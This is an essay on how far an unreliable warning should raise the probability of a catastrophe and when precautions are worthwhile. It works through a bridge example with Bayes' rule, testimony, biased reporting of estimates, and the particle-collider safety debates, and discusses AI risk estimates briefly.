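# Acting on a Doubtful Warning: Small Chances of Catastrophe When Expert Estimates Diverge

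## The case of the doubtful informant and the argument built on it

Many decisions about possible disasters begin with a warning from someone whose judgement is open to doubt. The listener thinks the danger is probably absent but must still decide whether to guard against it. This problem belongs partly to epistemology, the study of what people have reason to believe, and partly to decision theory, the study of what they have reason to do when they are unsure of the outcome. Governments, companies and committees face the same problem when experts give probabilities for a catastrophe that differ by a factor of ten or more, as experts on artificial intelligence (AI) now do.

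### The bridge

In a hypothetical case, a motorist on a long drive at night stops for petrol, and a man there tells him that the bridge ahead is down. The motorist knows the man and that he is often wrong, so he phones two road engineers and tells each what he has heard and from whom. One puts the chance that the bridge is down at 1%, the other at 10%. Neither has seen the bridge that night, and both think, as the motorist does, that it is probably standing.

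A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The engineers' credences that the bridge is down are 0.01 and 0.10. Odds express the same thing by comparing the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so 1% is odds of 1 to 99 and 10% is odds of 1 to 9. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the engineers are one order of magnitude apart on whether the bridge is down, though they nearly agree that it is standing, at 99% and 90%. The tenfold difference matters to the motorist because he could die if the bridge is down.

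The loss is the harm he suffers if the bridge is down and he takes no precaution. The cost of precaution is what he gives up by guarding against the danger, whether or not the bridge is down. If the bridge is standing, the warning was a false alarm, and heeding it wastes part of his night. The other possible mistake is a miss, in which he drives on although the bridge is down.

Which error is worse depends on the setting. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, borrows an illustration from Heather Douglas, who works on the responsibilities of scientists. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks in order to miss as few as possible. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse error there. For the motorist, as for the emergency room, missing a real danger is worse than responding to a false alarm.

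### The argument in five premises

Most people would tell him not to drive straight on. The reasoning behind that advice, which people then carry over to other hazards, has five premises when one writes it out:

1. After a discount for the informant's unreliability, the danger keeps a non-negligible probability, that is, one too large to treat as zero in the decision at hand.
2. Disagreement among the experts does not remove that probability.
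3. The loss is far greater than the cost of precaution.
4. A precaution is worth taking when the expected loss it averts exceeds its cost.
5. The hazard at issue is like the bridge in the respects that matter.

The conclusion is that one should act.

Expected loss, in premise 4, is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the motorist rates the loss at 10,000 on some scale of his own, and the time and fuel needed to reach another bridge upstream at 5. (The figures are invented, and 10,000 is probably too low for a man's life, but they keep the arithmetic easy.) The expected loss from driving on is 100 if the engineer who said 1% is right, and 1,000 if the engineer who said 10% is right. Both are far above 5, so he should take the other bridge, and he can decide this without finding out which engineer is the better judge.

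This is why premise 2 looks so secure in the bridge case. The engineers' disagreement could change the decision only if the precaution involved a loss of between 100 and 1,000, and the loss from taking the detour is far smaller.

The rule in premise 4 is much older than modern decision theory. Arnauld and Nicole, in their *Logic or the Art of Thinking* of 1662, complained that many people consider only the size of the harm they fear and not how likely it is. Their example is a princess who heard that a falling ceiling had crushed some people, and who from then on would not enter a house until someone had inspected it. She thought everyone else imprudent. She was right that ceilings sometimes fall and that a death is far worse than an inspection, so her case satisfies premise 3 and arguably premise 1. But she never weighed the chance of a collapse against a lifetime of inspections. Arnauld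 and Nicole concluded that the precautions such people take do them more harm than the remote accident threatens. An argument based only on the possibility and severity of a catastrophe omits the same comparison.

They also argue that great fear of thunderstorms is out of proportion, since by their estimate lightning kills at most one person in two million, and that the fear does not help anyone avoid being struck. Premise 4 includes the word "averts" because a large expected loss does not justify a measure that does not reduce it. For example, driving on with his hazard lights flashing would take the motorist almost no effort, but it would not keep him out of the river.

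Premises 3 and 4 are related to two well-known ideas. Price's title is a slogan for the first, the principle that a larger possible harm calls for action at a lower probability. In the second, Pascal's mugging, someone pushes that principle to its limit by claiming stakes so enormous that no probability seems small enough to ignore. We can decide what the motorist should do without either idea, because a 1% chance isn't tiny and a car in a river is believable.

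If someone could show directly that a flood or a new drug satisfied the first four premises, they would not need premise 5 or its comparison with a bridge. People use the comparison because the probability, the loss and the cost are harder to establish for the hazard they care about than for a bridge. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), for example, compares a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI with ordinary dangers and remarks that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug. But it also notes that inside an AI laboratory a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. A road engineer who says 10% may have in mind how often bridges of that type fail in a flood, so the two figures may not mean the same thing.

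### Three conclusions that people run together

The conclusion that "one should act" does not specify which action to take. The motorist has at least three options besides ignoring the warning, and the case for one is not automatically a case for the others.

He can investigate by stopping well short of the river and walking ahead with a torch, an inconvenience he might rate at 1 on his scale. Looking averts the loss only because he can find out before he is on the bridge and will turn round if he sees a gap. He can take a minor precaution by using the other bridge, an inconvenience he rates at 5. Or he can take a major one by turning back for the night, which would lose him the job he was due to start in the morning, a loss he rates at 300.

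If the engineer who said 10% is right, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000. Turning back costs 300, so premise 4 as it stands supports turning back. But that is the wrong advice when the other bridge is open, because the detour removes the whole danger for 5. Turning back would cost him another 295 and avert nothing more. The rule should therefore require each precaution to justify its extra cost compared with the next cheapest one, not just with doing nothing.

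Suppose instead that the other bridge is closed and the fog is too thick for a torch. Turning back is then the only precaution left, and whether the motorist should do so depends on which engineer he believes. At 1% the expected loss is 100 and he should drive on, unpleasant as that sounds. At 10% it is 1,000 and he should give up the journey. The same disagreement made no difference to whether he should look or go round. So premise 2 is safe enough when used to justify those small precautions, but much less safe when used to justify a large sacrifice.

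A much older text separates believing a warning from guarding against it. In the English Standard Version's Jeremiah 40:14–16, Johanan tells Gedaliah, the governor of Judah, that the king of the Ammonites has sent a man named Ishmael to kill him. Gedaliah does not believe it. When Johanan offers to kill Ishmael in secret, Gedaliah forbids it and accuses Johanan of speaking falsely. Ishmael then murders Gedaliah and many of those around him. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, discusses the story in a passage available in Hebrew and English in Hadran's *Niddah 61*. The rabbis blame Gedaliah for the other deaths, as though he had done the killing himself, because he should have heeded the warning. One of them, Rava, draws the general rule that a person should not accept a malicious report as true but should still take care in case it is.

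Rava's rule resembles premise 1 but uses no numbers. Under it, the hearer may go on disbelieving the informant, but disbelief is not a reason to do nothing. Later authorities limited what the hearer may do. Levy, in *Halakhot of Lashon Ha-ra and Rekhilut (3)*, a modern commentary on the Jewish law of harmful speech, explains that someone who hears rumours of a man's dishonesty may take his business elsewhere but may not actively harm the man. Levy also cites a ruling that a community had no right to impose the sanctions it had placed on a man solely because people suspected him of an illicit affair.

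By that standard Gedaliah was right to forbid the killing. His mistake was to take no other precaution, when a guard at the door would have wronged nobody. People still reject warnings because they dislike the drastic response proposed with them. Others make the opposite mistake and accept the drastic response because the warning deserved some attention.

Unlike the motorist's detour, which burdens only himself, Johanan's precaution would have killed someone else, Ishmael, who might have been innocent. Levy describes a dispute on this point, over whether someone who hears an unconfirmed rumour may pass it on so that others can protect themselves. One commentator holds that he must, because danger to others should concern him as much as danger to himself. The Chafetz Chayim, a leading authority on this branch of the law, appears to disagree. Levy takes his reasoning to be that either the person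 left unwarned or the subject of the rumour will suffer, and that the hearer has no right to choose between them. The burden of precaution in premises 3 and 4 therefore has to include what falls on other people, who bear nearly all of it for most public hazards.

### The argument in use

The philosopher Richard Chappell argues this way about a real hazard, artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* presents what he calls an ultra-minimal argument for worrying about AI safety. Chappell holds that superintelligence is only a matter of time and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of it arriving within five years. He thinks the stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He argues that credible near-term risks of this kind call for urgent investigation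 and precautions, and that a 1% chance within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.

Chappell applies something close to the first four premises directly to the hazard, without a bridge, so he does not need the fifth. His 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, and the chance of a catastrophe is smaller because the arrival might go well. If half of such arrivals ended in disaster, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5%, and if one in twenty did, it would be 0.05%. With human extinction as the loss, even 0.05% could easily justify a precaution that required little sacrifice. For one that required a lot, the chance that an arrival ends in disaster would matter a great deal. Chappell does not claim otherwise. He says in a footnote that there is a lot of room for disagreement about what form the response should take, and that he is arguing against people who think the subject is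 not worth discussing at all.

A reader who commented on the essay put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade at far less than 1% and saw nothing in current systems to raise that estimate. He also argued that the essay's conclusion would fail even if the chance were 1%, because nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that does not yet exist, and because companies, universities and governments already give the risk plenty of attention.

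On the point about probability, Chappell replied that a decade of extraordinary progress, in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, is a more likely candidate than a decade picked at random. Later news supports his reply. Axios reported in September 2026 that within a year frontier AI had made great leaps in autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research. On whether safety research achieves anything, Chappell said that he did not know enough to comment. Faster progress does not answer that objection, because it bears on how likely the danger is, not on whether any precaution would avert it. The motorist knows that the other bridge will get him across, but Chappell's argument names no precaution that anyone could claim to know will work. The objection does less damage to the call for investigation, because an investigation would also examine whether any precaution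 would work.

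## How far an unreliable warning should raise the probability of danger

Premise 1 is that the danger keeps a non-negligible probability even after a discount for the informant's unreliability. That depends on the size of the discount, which everyday habits of trust do not settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a default rule for conversation, under which a hearer may accept what a speaker asserts unless he has a special reason to object. One of its examples is a stranger giving directions to a petrol station. The motorist has such a reason, because he knows that his informant is often wrong, so he need not believe the warning. But the rule covers only outright belief, and the motorist needs to know how probable the danger is now that he has heard the warning.

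### Bayes' rule and the bridge

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the figure. Let D stand for "the bridge is down" and W for "the man warns". Then:

P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) / P(W)

P(not D given W) = P(W given not D) × P(not D) / P(W)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(W) and leaves the rule in terms of odds:

odds of D after the warning = odds of D before it × P(W given D) / P(W given not D)

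The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose that before the warning, the motorist put the probability that the bridge was down at 1 in 1,000. This prior might be reasonable for a bridge over a river in flood. He estimates that the man gives a warning on 80% of the nights when the bridge is down and on 5% of the nights when it is sound, so the likelihood ratio is 80/5, or 16. The warning therefore raises the odds that the bridge is down from 1:999 to 16:999, a probability of about 1.6%.

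Counting nights gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 such nights, the bridge is down on 100, and the man warns on 80 of them. It is sound on the other 99,900, and he warns on 4,995 of those. So 80 of his 5,075 warnings are true.

More than 98% of this man's warnings are false, yet each one should multiply the motorist's estimated odds of danger by 16. People who call an informant "usually wrong" often mean that most of his warnings are false. When the danger is rare, nearly every informant's warnings are mostly false, including those of good informants, but that does not make them worthless.

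If the man instead warns on 40% of the nights when the bridge is down and 20% of the nights when it is sound, the likelihood ratio is only 2 and the credence rises to about 0.2%. If he warns on 30% of nights whatever the state of the bridge, the ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 0.1%. Some of his warnings will still be true, but none of them is evidence that the bridge is down.

The danger remains, though, even when a warning is worthless. With the loss set at 10,000, a 0.1% chance is an expected loss of 10. That is twice the cost of the detour, so the motorist should take it even without a warning. The better informant's warning raises the expected loss to about 158, which changes the decision only for precautions that cost between 10 and 158. It would not justify turning back, which costs 300.

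Premise 1 can fail if the prior is low enough. If the chance of a failure was one in a million, the same man's warning raises it to 16 in a million, though he is exactly as reliable as before. The expected loss is then 0.16, so even a walk with a torch, at 1, is not worthwhile. Anyone who defends premise 1 for another hazard therefore has to show how probable that hazard was before the warning, not just that the person warning of it is sometimes right.

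The tenfold gap between the two engineers could come from either the prior or the likelihood ratio. If both accept a likelihood ratio of 16, the one who says 1% started from a prior near 1 in 1,600 and the one who says 10% from a prior near 1 in 145. If both started from 1 in 1,000, they assign the man's warning likelihood ratios of about 10 and 111. The motorist could ask them which number they disagree on, and would then know whether to look into the bridge's history or the man's.

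### Why a low error rate does not justify deference

Suppose a far better informant reports every night whether the bridge is down or sound, and is wrong only 5% of the time in either case. Over many nights, someone who simply believed him would be right about 95% of the time, however rare failures are, because he is equally accurate in both cases.

But nearly all of those beliefs would be that the bridge is sound. A report that it is down has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19, so with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the chance that the report is right is still below 2%. Although the policy has an excellent overall score, whenever the motorist hears of a failure, it leads him to believe something that his whole evidence makes improbable. This is the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a report by the accuracy of its source and forgetting how rare the reported event is.

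Deferring to the warning is simple because it requires no prior. Bayes' rule requires the prior and both error rates, but it keeps the motorist from concluding that the bridge is down or from overlooking that the danger has become almost nineteen times more probable.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes a view of trust that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. On this view, we reason that a speaker, or people like him, have generally been reliable about such things, so he is probably reliable now and what he says is probably true. Unless "such things" is read very narrowly, this argument leaves out how improbable the claim was to begin with. Hume did take that improbability into account when he wrote about miracles.

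### Hume's rule for improbable reports

In *Of Miracles*, Hume considers someone who claims to have seen a dead man restored to life. He asks whether it is more probable that this person should "deceive or be deceived" or that the event really happened, and he rejects the less probable explanation. For the bridge, a false warning has a probability of 5% and a failure has a probability of 0.1%, so by this test the motorist should not believe the man. Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion, since the probability of failure after the warning is still only 1.6%.

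Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with seeing that base rates matter, but shows that his rule fails when a report can be false in many ways. One of Millican's counterexamples is a lottery result reported in a newspaper. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets and the paper prints the right number 99% of the time. A woman who reads that her ticket has won should be 99% confident that it did. Under Hume's rule she should disbelieve the paper, because a misprint (1 in 100) is far more probable than a win (1 in 10,000). But a misprint could show any of 9,999 wrong numbers, so the chance that she lost and the paper printed her number by mistake is only about one in a million, compared with about 99 in a million that she won and the paper got it right.

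Richard Price, a contemporary critic of Hume's whom Millican quotes, made the opposite mistake of holding that a source that is wrong once in ten times gives a probability of nine in ten to whatever it reports, however unlikely the event was beforehand. His rule gives the right answer for the lottery but a badly wrong one for the bridge. Under Millican's own version of the rule, which works for both, a report raises the probability of an improbable event above one half only if a false report of that very event would be less probable than the event itself.

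"Often wrong" usually describes everything an informant says, so it doesn't tell us how often he gives false warnings about the bridge. Suppose that on nights when the bridge is sound, a man says something false half the time, but only one in fifty of his falsehoods is that the bridge is down. He then falsely reports a failure on 1% of those nights. If he also reports 80% of real failures, his likelihood ratio is 80, and the motorist's credence should rise to about 7%. He is wrong much more often than someone whose only fault is a 5% rate of false warnings about the bridge, but his warning is much better evidence. If a man were reliable on every subject except the bridge, which he worried about constantly, his warning would be weaker evidence than his general reputation suggests.

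Even Millican's version tests only whether the danger has become more likely than not, and premise 1 requires a much lower probability. A listener who rejects a warning because the informant is more likely to be mistaken has applied the test correctly, but he may still face a 1.6% chance of driving into a river.

### A witness who may be guessing

So far we have assumed the motorist knows how often the man warns in each case. Usually a hearer is unsure how reliable the informant is, and the warning is also evidence about that reliability. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, built a simple model of this problem for scientific instruments. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, examine how well the model works for testimony.

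In the model, the source is fully reliable with probability r, in which case he reports the danger when it exists and never otherwise. If he is not reliable he is a randomiser, who reports the danger with probability a whether it exists or not. Write h for the prior probability of the danger. After a warning:

probability of the danger = h(r + a(1 − r)) / (hr + a(1 − r))

probability that the source is reliable = hr / (hr + a(1 − r))

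The man who warns on 80% of bad nights and 5% of good ones fits this model with r = 0.75 and a = 0.2. His warning raises the motorist's credence in the danger from 0.1% to 1.6%, as before, but lowers the motorist's confidence that he is reliable from 75% to about 1.5%. The two final figures are close because, once he has given the warning, he can be reliable only if the bridge is down. In general, a warning lowers trust whenever the danger was less probable than a randomiser's warning (h < a).

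Merdes and colleagues give the example of a woman who doubts that vaccines cause autism and sees an acquaintance endorse the claim online. She should trust the acquaintance less and also consider the claim somewhat more likely. They mention experiments suggesting that, in simple cases, people do revise their trust in the source and their belief in the claim together.

The 1.6% already allows for the strong chance that the man is guessing. The motorist could easily count the improbability of a failure twice, once in the prior and again through his lower trust in the man. He would do this if he reasoned that a man who says such a thing has only a 1.5% chance of being reliable, and then discounted the warning on that basis. The likelihood ratio would drop to 1.075 and the credence to 0.11%, almost back where it started.

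The lower trust is relevant to the man's later reports. Even with those reports, Merdes and colleagues show that a hearer who carries forward the new trust and the new credence as if they were unconnected will reach different conclusions depending on the order of the reports.

The model is crude, since real informants are neither infallible nor pure guessers. It also leaves out the systematic liar, whom Merdes and colleagues consider through a rival model by the philosopher Erik Olsson. A warning from such a liar should lower the credence. But these liars must be rare, because to warn more often when the bridge is up than when it is down, a man would need some way of telling the difference. A man who knows nothing about the bridge warns equally often in both cases, so ordinary unreliability brings the credence back towards the prior but not below it.

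### Reasons for doubting the informant

A reason to doubt someone weakens their warning only if it lowers the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that they would warn if the danger were real divided by the probability that they would warn if it were not.

His track record is the most direct evidence, but a count of his false alarms is not enough. Fifty false alarms in a thousand safe nights is a much better record than fifty in sixty. The motorist also needs to know how often the man gave a warning when the bridge was down, and nobody can observe that rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. Merdes and colleagues distinguish between judging a source by outcomes, as one can with pregnancy tests, and judging it by whether its reports fit what the hearer already expects. When there are no outcomes to check, the hearer often has only expectations to go on. A person convinced that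 nothing is wrong will then judge everyone who warns him to be less reliable.

A motive to warn lowers the likelihood ratio because it produces warnings whether or not the danger is real. Suppose the man rents out rooms, and on 30% of the nights when he would otherwise have kept quiet, he gives a warning to keep a customer. The chance that he warns rises from 80% to 86% when the danger is real and from 5% to 33.5% when it isn't. The ratio falls from 16 to about 2.6, and the motorist's credence reaches only 0.26%. If the man instead collected the bridge toll, a warning would cost him money, and it should count for more if that stopped him from giving warnings he doubted.

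How much the motorist should trust the warning depends on how often a man in this position would lie about something like this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think a speaker's ability to deceive is itself a reason to demand more before trusting him, but nearly every speaker has that ability.

A person's lack of expertise weakens a warning only as far as the warning depends on expertise. Anyone at the river can see that part of a bridge has fallen into it, and an engineer who has not been there has no advantage. But it takes training to predict from cracks that the bridge will collapse next week. A layman might make that prediction almost as readily about a sound bridge as about a weak one, in which case the likelihood ratio of his warning would be close to 1.

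It also helps to know whether the man giving the warning is reporting the danger itself or only a sign of it. Bovens and Hartmann's full model deals with reports of signs. In their numerical example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and the source has a 50% chance of being reliable. An unreliable source reports at random, giving a positive report half the time. The sign has a 75% chance of appearing if the hypothesis is true and a 25% chance if it is false. A report of the sign raises the probability of the hypothesis to 62.5%, whereas a report of the hypothesis itself would raise it to 75% under the same assumptions. This comparison assumes that the source is as good at judging the hypothesis as at recognising the sign, which is usually untrue of a man with no training. He can be trusted to recognise police lights by the river but not to work out what they mean, so the motorist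 should ask him what he saw.

A source's other strange beliefs are harder to weigh. The philosopher Robert Fogelin uses a character called Henry, who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities, to argue that a low prior alone can make testimony unbelievable. McGrew's *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous* argues that Henry loses credibility because he tells several stories about unconnected events, much like someone who claims to have won the lottery again and again. If the man at the petrol station had told a string of such tales before he mentioned the bridge, the motorist should suspect that he says striking things whether or not they are true, and should raise the 5%.

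One odd belief is little reason to discount a warning that comes from an unrelated source. If a man who has just come from the river says the bridge is down, and he also thinks the moon landings were faked because of something he read, the second belief shows little about his eyesight. But if he thinks the bridge is down because of his horoscope, he would have thought so whatever its condition. His warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not raise the probability that the bridge is down.

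### When a second informant adds anything

Suppose a second man at the petrol station also says that the bridge is down, and that he too warns on 80% of bad nights and 5% of good ones. If the two men are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 256 and the motorist's credence rises to about 20%. Bovens and Hartmann define two sources as independent if, once one knows the truth, learning one source's report does not change the probability of the other's. Independent witnesses still tend to agree because they are looking at the same bridge, so agreement alone is no sign of collusion.

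If the second man repeats whatever the first one says, his warning leaves the credence at 1.6%. If he is equally likely to copy the first man or judge for himself, the probability that both warn is 72% if the bridge is down and about 2.6% if it is sound. The combined ratio is then about 27 and the credence about 2.7%, so an even chance of copying removes most of the rise from 1.6% to 20% that an independent second warning would produce.

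Two people's reports can also fail to be independent even if the two have never met, for instance if both misread the same road sign. The engineers heard of the warning from the motorist and have not seen the river, so they are judging his evidence rather than acting as extra witnesses.

Asking the first man again adds almost no support if he has already made up his mind, because he will give the same answer whether he is right or wrong. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second positive report from the same source always adds some support, because a randomiser might have given a different answer the second time. For the man at the petrol station, with r = 0.75 and a = 0.2, the credence would reach about 7%. The model's assumption suits an instrument that takes a fresh reading each time, but not a man who is repeating a settled opinion.

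Odd details can make independent warnings more convincing. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology*, addresses reports that seem too odd not to be true, where several independent witnesses inspire more confidence in an implausible story than in a plausible one. Suppose the bridge has ten spans, only one of which could have fallen, and both men say it was the seventh. Beforehand, the fall of the seventh span is a tenth as likely as the fall of some span. But if both men were mistaken and picked spans at random, they would both name the seventh only one time in a hundred. If a man who reports a real failure always names the right span, the match raises the credence from 20% to about 72%. It would not raise the credence at all if the second man had heard about the seventh span from the first.

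### Warnings that reach people because they are extreme

The motorist met one man by chance, but people who learn of a hazard from the news or a forwarded message have usually received a warning that someone passed on because it was alarming. Suppose twenty independent men look at the bridge each night, all with the same 80% and 5% rates, and the motorist hears only whether at least one of them gave a warning. If the bridge is down, a warning is practically certain. If it is sound, the chance of at least one warning is still 64%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, and the credence rises from 0.1% to only 0.16%, compared with 1.6% after the warning from the man he met by chance, who was no more reliable than any of the twenty. If the motorist then learned that the other nineteen had looked and given no warning, he should worry less than he did before he heard anything.

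Selective reporting also distorts numerical estimates. Suppose the true probability of a disaster is 1%, and three experts independently estimate it. Each is equally likely to say 0.1%, 1% or 10%, so none of them is biased on a scale of powers of ten. If the public hears only the highest estimate, it hears 10% in 19 of the 27 equally likely combinations, 1% in seven, and 0.1% in one. The reported figure is therefore ten times too high about 70% of the time. On average, it overstates the danger by two thirds of an order of magnitude, a factor of about 4.6. Reporting only the lowest estimate would understate the danger by the same factor.

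Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the same effect in choices between options and showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. When the options are equally valuable, the highest estimate is never lower than any particular one and is sometimes higher, so its average must exceed the true value. In their basic example, three options are all worth zero, the estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty estimates, the overstatement grows to about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

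Economists call a version of this in auctions the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) reports that when a class bids for a jar of coins, the winning bid is usually above the value of the coins even though the average bid is below it. The highest estimate in a set can therefore be too high even when the estimates are too low on average. Showing that the most alarming warning is exaggerated does not show that experts in general exaggerate.

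Smith and Winkler's remedy is to correct each estimate by Bayes' rule before comparing them. The correction moves an estimate towards a prior, and moves it further when the estimate is more prone to error. For example, suppose that hazards of some kind typically have a probability of 1%, and that the experts' errors are as large as the real differences between hazards. An estimate of 10% should then move halfway back to 1% on a scale of powers of ten, to about 3%. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes an overlapping paper that its author and two colleagues published a year after Smith and Winkler's. Both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the estimates as a group help to determine how far to move each one.

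The hazard with the most alarming estimate may well be the worst on the list, even though the curse means it is probably less bad than the estimate suggests. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values differ. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, but the highest estimate still belongs to the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. The overstatement is greatest when the true values are equal, as they are when several experts assess a single hazard.

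The curse also gives the motorist no reason to lower the engineer's 10% estimate, because he phoned two engineers and heard from both. If he had heard only the highest of several estimates, he should have reduced it, perhaps by a factor of four or five, to about 2%. On his figures, that would still be an expected loss of 200, compared with 5 for the detour.

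## When the reassuring estimate is itself unreliable

Suppose the motorist also meets the woman who designed the bridge, and she tells him not to worry because she has calculated that the chance of its being down on any given night is one in a billion. If he accepts that figure as his prior, the man's warning, with its likelihood ratio of 16, raises it only to 16 in a billion, and premise 1 fails. But people who offer reassurance make mistakes too, and a figure as low as one in a billion makes almost no allowance for such mistakes.

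### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X stand for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the argument is sound". The calculation gives P(X given A). A decision needs P(X), which also covers the case in which the argument fails:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

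In their example, a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument very solid and sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed. The reader also thinks that a catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again with a chance of 1 in 1,000. So:

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000)

The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so it would hardly change if the report's figure had been one in a trillion.

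With these numbers for the bridge, the motorist's prior would be one in a million, still too low for the man's warning to justify even a walk with a torch. A thousandfold correction to a tiny probability changes a decision only when the loss is vast. As Ord and colleagues say, an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, unlike the same added chance of a house fire. The correction also matters little when the stated probability is already substantial, like the engineer's 10%.

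When an argument puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, doubt about the argument should raise the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt about an argument that disaster is practically certain should lower the estimate. If the estimate is middling, doubt could just as well lower it as raise it.

The formula also applies to claims that something is impossible. *Dampening theoretical noise by arguing backwards*, a later post by Sandberg, suggests that an argument for zero risk establishes only about a 99% chance of zero risk.

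### How often scientific arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. Each has to be good enough for the purpose, and each has failed in practice. The theory was at fault when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

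As evidence of overall error rates, Ord and colleagues cite a study of a large database of medical papers. Journals had retracted only about 6 papers in 100,000, but the study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on them. Ord and colleagues infer that a risk analyst might plausibly make a mistake in 1 of every 1,000 simple calculations. They also report that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding and transcription.

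None of these rates is quite right for the formula. If "flawed" covers every slip, P(not A) is high, but P(X given not A) should be low, because most slips, such as rounding errors, are unlikely to overturn the conclusion. If it covers only errors that invalidate the case for safety, P(not A) is lower and P(X given not A) is higher. Combining the error rate from the broad definition with the chance of disaster from the narrow one exaggerates the danger.

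### The dispute over particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their argument on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) on Long Island started up, some people feared that it might create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might convert the nuclei around it into strange matter and grow until it consumed the Earth.

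*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, answered that theory alone was enough to confidently rule out such a disaster, and added evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article by Eric Johnson, explains that cosmic rays have been causing collisions similar to the collider's on the Moon and elsewhere for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

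Another group, led by the physicist Arnon Dar, used the same kind of evidence to calculate that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation, and concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, showed that a yearly risk of 2 in a billion adds up to a high probability of destroying the planet over that period. Kent also stressed that the figure was a bound, the largest risk compatible with the observations, and not an estimate of the risk. He reports that Jaffe and colleagues at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after he criticised it.

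Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the Dar group's argument. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to bound. Part of the safety case for RHIC did turn out to be flawed. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The episode shows that experts can overlook a gap in an important safety argument, and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

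The dispute resumed over the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) gave CERN's answer in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of the LHC's collisions have struck the Earth since it formed. That is roughly a hundred thousand times the number of collisions planned for the LHC, and the Sun has received about a billion times the planned number. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

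The comparison with cosmic rays has one weak point, which Ellis and colleagues acknowledge. A cosmic ray strikes something nearly at rest, so whatever the collision creates flies on at great speed. In the LHC two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be slow enough to stay in the Earth. A charged black hole made by a cosmic ray would still stop inside the Earth, but an uncharged one might pass through. In that case, the Earth's survival would be little evidence that slow ones are safe.

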